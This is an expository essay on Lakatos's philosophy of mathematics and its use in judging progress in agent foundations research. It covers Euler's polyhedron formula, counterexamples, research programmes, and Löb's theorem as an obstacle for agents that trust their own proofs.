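# Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics as a standard for progress in agent foundations research

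## Agent foundations and Lakatos's two accounts of progress

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents that form beliefs, predict, act and sometimes modify themselves. Its researchers study what such agents can and cannot do in principle, and they hope the answers will help people build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that stays safe. They produce definitions and theorems but few empirical predictions, so the usual way of judging a science's progress, by testing its predictions, is of little help. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote one account of how knowledge grows in mathematics and another of how it grows in empirical science, but agent foundations fits neither neatly.

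### What the field studies and who works in it

*Agent foundations* (Alex Altair, 2025) describes the work as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon, agents, almost entirely through mathematics. Altair spends the day reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. Altair's model is Alan Turing, who worked out in 1936 what computation is without running tests on computers. Altair admits that the field has not settled which mathematical objects it should study, and some readers doubt that theory can settle this without experiments.

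According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, agent foundations aims to formalise notions such as agency, optimisation and abstraction, then find impossibility results and necessary conditions for safe systems, and eventually design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

Some results in agent foundations are definitions. A logical inductor, for example, is a sequence of probabilities for logical sentences that no trading strategy running in polynomial (roughly, feasible) time can exploit. Other results are existence proofs, such as the proof that reflective oracles exist. These oracles answer questions about the output probabilities of machines that may consult the same oracle. Still others describe what agents cannot do. The Löbian obstacle, for example, is that an agent relying on proofs in a theory cannot prove that a successor relying on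 the same theory is trustworthy.

All three came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and its collaborators, after the institute turned to technical research in 2013. MIRI's leaders later lost confidence in much of its research. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled concluding in December 2020 that a separate research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", and described its support for agent foundations in 2021 and 2022 as smaller in scale. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) praised the Agent Foundations team's "stellar work" but announced that it was parting with the team. A member of MIRI explained in the comments that the leadership did not have enough hope in this line of work to keep paying for it, but still thought it good that the work existed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of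 a job for a little over a month.

The research continued in smaller units. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* of January 2026 describes independent work, funded by grants and donations for 2025 and 2026, that produced two papers on self-modification. AFFINE, a network set up by former MIRI researchers and their supporters, ran its first seminar in spring 2026, which it listed as running from 28 April to 28 May in Hostačov, near Prague. AI Safety Tracker listed a theory conference in Berkeley for August 2026, with agent foundations among its topics. Few researchers work in the field. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of one to ten full-time workers study tiling agents, which are agents that approve building successors that share their reasoning and goals. This is a rough figure from a survey that allowed about two hours per entry.

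The organisers' account of the seminar, *AFFINE a retrospective*, calls the field "pre-paradigmatic". The thirty participants came to look for the right way to frame the problem, and the organisers at one point halted the event because people were concentrating too much on presentable output. They also observe that AI models are getting very good at technical mathematics once someone has stated the problem clearly, and quote Demski saying that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for making steady progress. This makes the question of standards more pressing, because if proofs become easy to produce, a growing number of theorems is little evidence that the field is advancing.

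### Terms from logic and probability

A *formal theory* consists of an exact language, a list of starting sentences (axioms) and rules for deriving further sentences, all precise enough for a machine to check each step of a derivation. A toy example has one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, which derives "n + 2 is even" from "n is even". It yields "4 is even" in two steps and never yields "3 is even".

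*Peano arithmetic* is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction: whatever holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. Write S(y) for the number after y. Two of the axioms are then x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), and 1 + 1 = 2 follows from them:

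S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).

A sentence is *provable* in a theory when a finite chain of permitted steps leads to it from the axioms, as the two steps above lead to 1 + 1 = 2. Logicians can code any such chain as a number, so they can write "Peano arithmetic proves that 1 + 1 = 2" as a statement about numbers in the language of Peano arithmetic itself. They abbreviate "φ is provable" as □φ.

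A theory is *consistent* when it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Adding the axiom 0 = 1 to Peano arithmetic makes it inconsistent, because Peano arithmetic already proves that 0 and 1 differ. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. Agents that trust their own proofs face a closely related problem.

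A function is *computable* when some program returns the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. For example, a program can determine whether any given number is prime. No program can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, but this question is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can output a series of guesses that changes only finitely many times and ends on the right answer. The guessing program starts with "never halts", runs the other program step by step, and switches to "halts" if it stops. Its final guess is always right, but an observer can't in general be sure that the final guess has arrived.

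An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers every question of some fixed kind in one step, including questions that no program can answer. A single query to an oracle for halting would decide whether a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will ever stop.

A *prior* is the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and one toss lands heads. The probability that it is two-headed rises to (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = ⅔. But if the coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten, this person can never learn that, because a hypothesis with prior zero keeps probability zero however the coin lands. Agents who must learn how other agents behave can fail in the same way.

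An *asymptotic guarantee* is a theorem about what happens in the long run, without a limit on how long that takes. For example, the proportion of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin converges to one half with probability one, even if the first million tosses all land heads. Such guarantees also appeal to safety researchers outside agent foundations. Arb Research describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute to prove that a safety process will meet its specification in the limit, given enough data, training time and network capacity, though this leaves open how much is enough.

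### Proofs and refutations

Lakatos fled Hungary in 1956, wrote a doctorate at Cambridge on the logic of mathematical discovery, and joined Karl Popper's department in London in 1960. Popper held that scientific theories are bold guesses that scientists should try hard to refute. Lakatos's first doctrine, the method of proofs and refutations, applies much of this view to mathematics, where Popper had not thought it belonged. It appeared in 1963–64 as a classroom dialogue in four articles, and as a book after Lakatos's death.

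The class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra: vertices minus edges plus faces equals two. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. After the teacher presents a proof, a student offers a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a Popperian student demands that the teacher throw the conjecture away, but the teacher refuses. On this view, a proof breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas. Even if it fails to establish the conjecture, it is still valuable because it gives critics more places to look for the fault.

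Lakatos calls a counterexample *global* when it refutes the conjecture and *local* when it refutes a lemma. The hollow cube is global, and whether it is also local depends on the proof's lemmas. His characters find six ways to respond to counterexamples. The better ones improve the theorem and can produce a *proof-generated concept*, which is defined as it is because the proof of a valued conjecture needs that definition.

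This matches how agent foundations researchers describe their work. They begin with a loose notion such as trust, try to prove something about it, run into an obstacle and revise the notion. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* gives a small example. A paper for a 2024 conference treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects the agent knows and can count on. Its 2025 successor allows any action to have some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls the change an incremental improvement, and it is one on Lakatos's account of mathematics because the new treatment no longer relies on a convenient assumption.

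The account does not provide a way to judge the enterprise as a whole. A group could do exemplary work improving a theorem for thirty years, and the theorem might still have nothing to do with the problem that motivated it.

### Research programmes

Lakatos's second doctrine does allow judgements of that size. It began with the complaint, against Popper, that scientists keep theories that observation has contradicted and are often right to. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines astronomers who test a theory of gravity on a system of radio stars and get positions that conflict with it. Those positions depend on a theory of radio-optics, which may itself be wrong, so the conflict shows only that something in the combination is wrong. Even where a refutation is real, he argues, scientists abandon the old theory only when they have a better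 one. Mercury's orbit had long disagreed with Newton's theory, but astronomers gave the theory up only when Einstein offered another.

In the full 1970 version of his account, Lakatos appraises a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a protected hard core and a plan for development, which he calls the positive heuristic. In Newton's programme, the hard core consists of the laws of motion and gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds it, for example about which bodies exist and how heavy they are. When a planet strays from its predicted path, Newtonians keep the laws and change the belt, perhaps by looking for an unseen body pulling on the planet. The positive heuristic helps them decide where to look.

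Protecting a core in this way could excuse any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos also judges whether a programme is making progress. A programme is *progressive* if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessor did not and observation confirms some of them. It is *degenerating* if it makes no new predictions or if its new predictions keep failing. The predictions must also be surprising given rival programmes and common opinion. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. In Lakatos's account, Marxists predicted that socialist societies would be free of revolutions and then found explanations for the 1956 uprising in Budapest.

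These verdicts are provisional, as a case from Lakatos's own circle shows. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, classed the environmental programme for explaining group differences in measured intelligence as degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the environmental programme took the lead thirteen years later, when James Flynn's work showed large differences between generations that heredity could not explain.

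### The gap between the two doctrines

Much of Lakatos's account of research programmes applies to agent foundations. Alex Altair is "pretty sure" that concepts such as *corrigible agent* (roughly, one that accepts correction) mark real divisions in nature and that mathematics can capture them. That conviction behaves like a hard core, because a researcher can always blame a failed formalism instead of giving up the conviction. The formalisms would then be the protective belt. But the field has no confirmed novel predictions, so under a literal reading of the 1970 definition it is degenerating. The same reading makes number theory degenerating too, which suggests that the definition needs adapting before anyone applies it to agent foundations. Altair and Elizabeth run into a similar problem with Thomas Kuhn's vocabulary when they discuss how chaos theory acquired its paradigm. Altair thinks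 agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, and so is unsure what having a paradigm would mean for it.

In 1968 Lakatos assessed a programme that made no empirical predictions, Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how evidence can partially confirm scientific theories. Carnap solved some of the sub-problems this raised, met further sub-problems inside them, and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. He accepted changing the problem if the new one is more interesting and important, but warned that in extreme cases people end up solving "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". Agent foundations researchers have reason to heed this warning, since they too study idealised reasoners and their problems also lead to further sub-problems. But the test depends heavily on what counts as interesting,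 and Carnap's admirers presumably found the urn problems interesting.

Later writers have mixed the two doctrines. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Lakatos' Undone Work*, Nagler, Pillin and Sarikaya (2022) summarise an article in which Eugene Chua applies concepts from *Proofs and Refutations* to E. T. Jaynes's information-theoretic account of statistical mechanics and finds that account degenerative. Nagler and colleagues write that Lakatos meant to extend his philosophy of science to mathematics but died in 1974 before doing so. Nobody seems to have published an extended appraisal of agent foundations along these lines.

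Any such appraisal has to account for how the field's successes typically come about. Researchers first list *desiderata*, properties that a good theory or reasoner ought to have. For instance, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences might be required to eventually give a probability near 1 to each provable sentence. Later, someone defines an object and proves that it satisfies the list. Can such a proof count as the kind of novelty that makes a programme progressive, even though the desiderata were written down earlier?

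There is a strong case that an object should get no credit for meeting the list of requirements it was built to meet. Its designers had the list in front of them and would have discarded any construction that failed it. Lakatos, at least at first, gave no credit for predicting what everyone already knew, and meeting a specification looks much like fitting a curve to existing data.

But desiderata can conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions that each look harmless. A list of demands on a reasoner might be impossible to meet in the same way, so a proof that one object meets them all can be a real discovery. How significant the discovery is depends on how doubtful the outcome was beforehand, and researchers who write their own lists can choose demands that are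 easy to meet. The case for calling a theorem a discovery would be stronger if the object also turned out to have valuable properties that nobody had put on the list, or if it solved a problem that people outside the field already had.

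## How counterexamples improve a theorem: Lakatos on Euler's formula

Leonhard Euler checked his conjecture about polyhedra, V − E + F = 2 (vertices, edges and faces), on prisms, pyramids and other solids before he had a proof. The classroom dialogue in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) opens when the class already believes the conjecture. The teacher then offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The students object to particular steps of this proof, and these steps are easy to follow on a cube.

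### Cauchy's proof and the solids that break it

If the cube were a hollow shell of thin rubber, we could cut out one face and stretch the other five flat on a blackboard. They would form a small square inside a larger one, with lines joining the corners. There are still 8 vertices and 12 edges but only 5 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces is now 1. If every flat network of this sort gives 1, then every polyhedron gives 2, because putting the missing face back adds 1.

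The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel. The cube's network needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 is still 1.

The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time. Removing a triangle also removes either one edge, or two edges and a vertex, and the sum stays the same in both cases. After nine removals, one triangle remains, and its sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

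The proof relies on three lemmas, which Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, set out separately:

1. Any polyhedron that has lost a face will stretch flat.
2. Every new diagonal creates a new face.
3. Removing a triangle takes away either one edge, or two edges and a vertex, and the process ends with a single triangle.

These three claims are all false, but according to Lakatos, it did not occur to Cauchy or many other excellent nineteenth-century mathematicians to question them.

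| Solid | V − E + F | Lemma it refutes | Refutes the conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 3 | No |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside (nested cubes) | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Small cube sitting on a larger one (crested cube) | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Drilled cube with two ring-shaped faces | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | 1 and 2 | No |
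| Kepler's "urchin", with twelve star-shaped faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | 1 | Yes |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | None, as stated | Yes |

Cutting a face from one of the nested cubes leaves the other cube closed, so the whole surface will not lie flat. Two mathematicians found this kind of solid in mineral collections. Johann Hessel's specimens were cubes of lead sulphide inside translucent crystals of calcium fluoride. The joined tetrahedra fail the first lemma because too many faces meet at the shared edge to lie flat. The picture frame fails it because a rubber frame would inflate into a ring rather than a ball.

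The crested cube does stretch flat. The problem is the top of the larger cube, which forms a square ring around the base of the smaller one. An edge drawn from the ring's outer boundary to its inner boundary leaves the ring in one piece, so it creates no new face.

The picture frame and the drilled cube are both blocks with a square tunnel through them, and differ only in the edges on their two ends. On each end of the frame, four edges join the outer corners to the inner ones, dividing the end into four faces. Removing these eight edges turns each end into a single ring-shaped face. The solid then has 8 fewer edges and 6 fewer faces, so the sum rises from 0 to 2. The tunnel lowers the sum by 2 and each ring raises it by 1, and in the drilled cube these effects happen to cancel.

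### Local and global counterexamples

An ordinary cube refutes the third lemma. A student removes a triangle from the middle of the network without removing any edge or vertex. The cube still obeys the formula, so it is a local counterexample, not a global one, and the right response is to mend the proof. The teacher restricts the step to triangles on the boundary, but the student finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle, by then on the boundary, removes two edges but no vertex and leaves two separate triangles. The teacher falls back on a weaker lemma, that *some* order of removal works. Cauchy thought it trivial to find one. Lakatos credits H. Reichardt with the first proof, in 1941, that such an order always exists for polyhedra that satisfy the first lemma.

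The picture frame is both a global and a local counterexample. It refutes the conjecture and also a lemma in the proof, so a mathematician can use the proof to find what went wrong. Lakatos recommends making that lemma a condition of the theorem.

The cylinder is a harder case. It has three faces (top, bottom and curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so the sum is 1 instead of 2. Yet it seems to satisfy the lemmas. It can be flattened once the bottom is removed. A diagonal joins two vertices, so the cylinder has none, and the claim that every diagonal creates a new face is vacuously true of it. When a counterexample is global but not local, the theorem does not follow from the stated lemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the remedy is to find a hidden lemma that the proof needed and that the counterexample also refutes.

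Later in the dialogue, a student named Alpha proposes two hidden lemmas: that the flattened surface stays in one piece whichever face is removed, and that every face awaiting division has at least one diagonal. The cylinder violates both. Another student, Gamma, objects that nobody had these assumptions in mind before the cylinder appeared. The complaint is fair, because anyone free to discover "hidden" lemmas after each refutation can rescue any theorem. Alpha's lemmas are still defensible, because anyone can check that Cauchy's argument fails without them.

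### Six responses to a counterexample

Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, list the six methods that Lakatos distinguishes.

*Surrender* means dropping the conjecture, as the Popperian student wanted to do because of the nested cubes. The teacher still values the proof, because it connects a question about solids with the theory of rubber sheets. Surrender seems premature here, since so many solids obey the formula, but it would be sensible for a conjecture that held in only a few cases.

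*Monster-barring* saves the conjecture by redefining its terms. When presented with the nested cubes, the student Delta replies that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so these are two polyhedra. To exclude the joined tetrahedra, Delta requires that exactly two polygons meet at each edge. Delta also rejects the urchin, because the edges of its star-shaped faces cross and so the faces are not polygons. The conjecture still reads "for all polyhedra", but "polyhedra" now covers much less than it did. Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons that obeys the formula. Lakatos's footnotes show that Richard Baltzer had more or less proposed this in 1860, and that Ernest de Jonquières seriously used some of Delta's other definitions in 1890. August Möbius introduced the rule about two polygons at each edge to exclude the joined tetrahedra, and some modern textbooks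 still repeat it without explaining why it is there.

*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexamples and excluding them by name. Beta claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure", which describes the joined tetrahedra. The crested cube has none of these, but the formula still fails for it. Simon Lhuilier made a similar mistake in 1812–13. He and his editor were sure that his list of exceptions was complete, but Hessel found the joined tetrahedra twenty years later. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This is much safer, but it excludes many polyhedra that satisfy the formula. An L-shaped block isn't convex, yet 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

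*Monster-adjustment* reinterprets the counterexample so that it obeys the conjecture. Rho denies that the urchin has any star-shaped faces and instead counts 60 ordinary triangles, 90 edges and 32 vertices, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. This count is correct, but it does not invalidate the earlier one, which is also correct. Alpha asks why anyone should accept only the count that suits the conjecture. Louis Poinsot seems to have changed his view of such solids without saying so. In 1809 he reported that some star-shaped polyhedra violate the formula, but in 1858 he wrote that it holds for all polyhedra, including those.

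The teacher's own method, *lemma-incorporation*, makes the refuted lemma a condition of the theorem. A polyhedron is *simple* if it can be stretched flat after a face is removed, and a face is *simply connected* if every diagonal cuts it in two. The theorem becomes V − E + F = 2 for simple polyhedra with simply connected faces. Identifying the right lemma takes care. Beta expects the teacher to deal with the crested cube by requiring triangular faces, which would exclude the ordinary cube. But the crested cube had refuted only the narrower claim that every diagonal cuts a face in two.

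In the narrow sense, *proofs and refutations* extends lemma-incorporation to hidden lemmas. Mathematicians treat their list of lemmas as another guess, and when a counterexample like the cylinder turns up, they search the proof for an unstated assumption. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes the full procedure from Lakatos's book. After repairing the theorem, mathematicians look for the same lemma in the proofs of other theorems, recheck whatever they had deduced from the refuted conjecture, and study the old counterexamples as examples of something new.

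This still leaves open how many lemmas to turn into conditions. Delta, by now a convert, wants to include them all at once. Alpha points out that the proof also assumes that triangles have three sides, which nobody wants as a condition in the theorem. The class decides to leave out lemmas that are trivially true or that follow from the others. The cylinder then shows that judgments about what is trivial can be unreliable.

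### Where the condition comes from and what it costs

The better responses to a counterexample take their conditions from the proof. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, uses this to distinguish them from monster-barring, exception-barring and monster-adjustment, which all change the conjecture or its terms without using the proof. She argues that this leaves it unclear whether the altered conjecture is true. Beta's list of known exceptions has this problem because it may omit exceptions that nobody has found yet.

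In practice, the distinction between exception-barring and lemma-incorporation is less sharp. Beta observes that exception-barring ranges from the crudest kind, which ignores the proof, to the best kind, which examines the proof so closely that it becomes lemma-incorporation. The teacher also accepts a common routine in which mathematicians first prove a theorem for a safe case, such as convex polyhedra, then ask which assumptions the proof used and drop the others. So a convenient restriction in a first paper is a serious fault only if researchers never go back to check whether the proof needs it.

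A condition taken from the proof can still narrow the theorem too much. The teacher's theorem excludes the drilled cube, which is not simple and has ring-shaped faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this solid to argue that finding where the formula holds is less important than finding how V, E and F are related in general.

One of Lakatos's students makes progress on the general problem by gluing polyhedra together. Two separate polyhedra, each of which obeys the formula, have a total of 4. Glue them along a pair of matching faces and those two faces disappear. The merged outlines lose as many vertices as edges, so the total falls to 2. If the pieces meet along two pairs of faces instead, as two halves of a picture frame do, four faces disappear and the total is 0. Each further tunnel lowers it by another 2. Ring-shaped faces have the opposite effect, since each one raises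 the total by 1. For a connected surface with g tunnels and r ring-shaped faces, each with a single hole,

V − E + F = 2 − 2g + r.

Bağçe and Başkent give the topologists' formula, 2 − 2g, for surfaces without rings, and report a more elaborate version from the dialogue that allows for rings. The elaborate version gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the picture frame, 2 − 0 + 1 = 3 for the crested cube and 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 for the drilled cube. This is a much better result than any of the restricted theorems because it explains why the drilled cube obeys Euler's formula and also covers the picture frame.

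### Concepts that proofs produce

"Simple polyhedron" is a proof-generated concept, because nobody would have had much reason to define it before seeing Cauchy's proof. Werndl points out that appearing in some proof is not enough to make a concept proof-generated, because every useful definition eventually appears in one.

Uniform convergence is the best-known example. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous. But take the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1. Each is continuous. At every x below 1 the values shrink towards 0, while at x = 1 they remain 1, so the limit has a sudden jump. The proof has to compare the limit f at a point a with its value at a nearby point x, by way of some function fₙ in the sequence:

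|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(a)| + |fₙ(a) − f(a)|.

The middle term is small when x is close to a, because fₙ is continuous. The first term is harder, because the same n has to make it small for all nearby x. This is impossible for the powers of x near 1. At x = 0.9 the 44th power is below 0.01, but at x = 0.99 only the 459th is, and the required power keeps growing as x approaches 1. A sequence converges *uniformly* if, for any desired accuracy, a single n is large enough for every x. The proof works under this stronger condition. Lakatos credits Philipp Seidel with finding the flaw and the concept in the 1840s.

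Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set is a harder case to motivate without the proof. Start with a rough notion of size μ*, which applies to every set and comes from covering the set with simple pieces such as intervals. A set E is measurable if it divides every set A without any discrepancy in size:

μ*(A) = μ*(A ∩ E) + μ*(A ∖ E).

Few people would define "having a size" this way. Werndl quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos, who wrote in 1950 that the definition's greatest justification was its complete success in proving the extension theorem, which extends a measure from simple sets to a much larger family. Lakatos took this as a clear example of his view and thought it didn't matter whether the definition was intuitive.

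If a definition's merit comes from a theorem, it can't exceed the theorem's merit. Researchers could choose a conjecture of no interest, introduce whatever definition makes it provable, and describe the definition as proof-generated. Werndl accepts that the justification depends on the conjecture's value, and says that what makes a conjecture valuable in general needs further research. She also finds other reasonable ways to justify a definition, such as showing that it captures a useful idea people already had.

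Counterexamples can also change concepts by widening them, which Lakatos calls *concept-stretching*. Before the nested cubes came up, the class had no need to decide whether a polyhedron was a solid or a surface, and the teacher had assumed that everyone could recognise one. Delta complains that the critics are expanding the concept, while Alpha accuses Delta of contracting it. Both are partly right, since the old usage did not settle the matter. Some stretching is plainly fruitful. Counting the picture frame as a polyhedron, for example, led to a general theorem about tunnels. Accepting the cylinder requires stretching "edge" to cover a circle with no endpoints, and refusing to do that is less clearly dogmatic.

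Lakatos's editors held that modern rigorous proofs are not fallible in any serious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, but only because mathematicians have decided not to stretch the logical concepts that such proofs use, and it adds that the axioms may still be wrong. But in agent foundations, even if a computer has checked every step of a theorem about trust between agents, critics can still argue that the formal definition leaves out part of what people mean by trust. Lakatos used the term "heuristic falsifier" for an informal theorem that conflicts with a formal theory in this way.

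### Whether mathematics really grows like this

Many philosophers doubt that Euler's formula is typical. Brendan Larvor, in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, writes that refutations are rare in general and "almost non-existent in twentieth-century mathematics". He also reports the common criticism that no other theorem developed in quite this way. Corfield adds that mathematicians' recent discussions of how to generalise the idea of a smooth space look nothing like the method of proofs and refutations. He also thinks Lakatos fails to explain how concepts change once a theory has axioms.

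Lakatos anticipated part of this when he had the teacher in his dialogue warn that proving improves a conjecture mainly in young, growing theories and may not in mature ones. Agent foundations is young, and much of it draws on metamathematics, the mathematical study of formal theories, where Lakatos expected readers to recognise his patterns. Werndl points out that he also applied them to Carathéodory's work of 1914, so he can hardly have meant to exclude the twentieth century. But these few cases do not show that the patterns are common, and Werndl's study of twentieth-century definitions of randomness found several kinds of justification that Lakatos had missed.

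A second reply is that refutations happen mostly out of sight, before publication. Martin and Pease found that 37% of a sample of discussions on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, acknowledged an error. They also analysed an online collaboration on a single problem, in which 33% of the 174 comments were examples and only 24% helped to develop the final proof. These findings support the idea that published papers hide much trial and error. They do not establish that counterexamples drive the process, since an error may be a slip in algebra and most examples are probably not counterexamples.

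The most helpful reply is that a counterexample need not contradict the theorem. Larvor notes that Lakatos moves from logical counterexamples to "heuristic" ones, which are consistent with a theorem but reveal a weakness in it, such as a lack of generality. The drilled cube is a heuristic counterexample to the teacher's theorem. Such cases are surely more common than outright refutations. However, Lakatos's claim becomes less informative as the term "counterexample" widens, and Larvor warns against searching history for anything that might count as a falsifier "by some stretch of language".

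The dialogue is also not accurate history. Lakatos called it "distilled" history and put the real events in the footnotes. One character makes a historical claim that Lakatos admits in a footnote is false, with the excuse that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also made up a quotation from Galileo. Critics have asked whether this is history at all. Bağçe and Başkent reply that the departures do not matter, because Lakatos was interested in how theories change, not in precise chronology. But they do matter if the dialogue is supposed to be evidence that mathematics usually progresses in this way, since Lakatos arranged the events to fit. The distinction between a condition that a proof needs and one that merely excludes a known counterexample does not depend on the history, and a reader can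 check it against any published theorem.

### Questions for classifying a response

- Does the counterexample refute the conjecture, a step of its proof, or both? If it refutes only the conjecture, which unstated assumption does it violate?
- Did the researchers abandon the conjecture, redefine its terms, reinterpret the counterexample or add a condition?
- Which step of the proof fails without the new condition or definition? If nobody can name one, the response is probably monster-barring or exception-barring.
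- Which cases that satisfied the original conjecture does the new theorem leave out?
- Did anyone later remove the restriction, find the same condition in other proofs, or prove a theorem that covers the excluded cases?
- Would the repaired theorem matter to someone who had no part in choosing its definitions?

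## The Löbian obstacle as a counterexample to self-trusting agents

The Löbian obstacle refutes a naive conjecture about self-trusting agents, at least in its most direct form. The conjecture is that an agent that acts only when it has proved the action safe can approve a successor that works to the same standard. This seems obvious because the agent relies on that standard for everything else it does, but by 1955 logicians had found the reason it fails.

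### Why an agent might rely on proofs

In June 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI announced a draft paper, written with Marcello Herreshoff, about agents that build or rewrite agents. His announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that proofs are of interest because an AI that modifies itself many times should not run a new risk of disaster each time. If each change carries an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, an AI that makes 1,000 changes has only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Testing may lower the risk per change but will rarely remove it. A proof adds no separate risk at each step, provided its axioms are true.

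Yudkowsky conceded that the paper describes something very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. That description isn't enough to build a chess computer, but someone who can't give it is confused about chess.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an earlier design for self-modification by proof, the Gödel machine, which replaces its own program once it has proved that switching has the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are simpler. They have a goal that an action either achieves or does not, and they don't maximise anything.

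### What the parent has to prove

Let T be a formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic and describes the agent's surroundings, and let □φ now mean "T proves φ". Let G(b) be the sentence "action b achieves the goal". The parent agent takes an action b only if T proves G(b).

Building a successor is one of the actions open to the parent. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same T. To keep things simple, assume that it always finds some action to take. The parent can read the successor's program, so T proves, for each action b:

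if the successor takes b, then □G(b).

To approve the successor, the parent needs T to prove something slightly different:

if the successor takes b, then G(b).

The two lines differ only by the box. The parent can remove the box if, for every action b the successor might take, T proves □G(b) → G(b), which means that if T proves G(b), then G(b) is true.

The parent would not need this if it could predict exactly what the successor will do, but a successor that predictable would hardly be an improvement on the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the parent to reason about the successor's actions in general terms, without predicting each one. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

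### Löb's theorem and its proof

The Löbian obstacle arises from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955): if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The converse is trivial, because if T proves φ, it also proves that any statement implies φ. So T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" exactly when it proves φ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case. For example, let φ be the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ.

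The proof needs three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because checking a finite proof is a calculation, and T is strong enough to reproduce any such calculation. D2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A gives a proof of B. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out inside T.

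The proof also needs a self-referential sentence. Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers yields a sentence λ for which T proves λ ↔ (□λ → φ). Roughly, λ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each line below. The derivation is a slightly expanded version of the one Halbach and Visser (2014) give in *The Henkin Sentence*.

1. λ → (□λ → φ), from the choice of λ.
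2. □(λ → (□λ → φ)), from 1 by D1.
3. □λ → □(□λ → φ), from 2 by D2.
4. □λ → (□□λ → □φ), from 3 by D2.
5. □λ → □□λ, by D3.
6. □λ → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the assumption.
8. □λ → φ, from 6 and 7.
9. λ, from 8 and the choice of λ.
10. □λ, from 9 by D1.
11. φ, from 8 and 10.

The proof uses the assumption only at step 7. The first six steps hold for any φ and show that if λ is provable, so is φ.

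At his referee's suggestion, Löb added that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. "If this sentence is true, then so is A" appears to prove A, whatever A is. Step 7 needs no separate justification when "true" replaces "provable", since nobody doubts that a true sentence holds. In the original argument, step 7 has to be established separately, and the result is a theorem about what follows if it can be.

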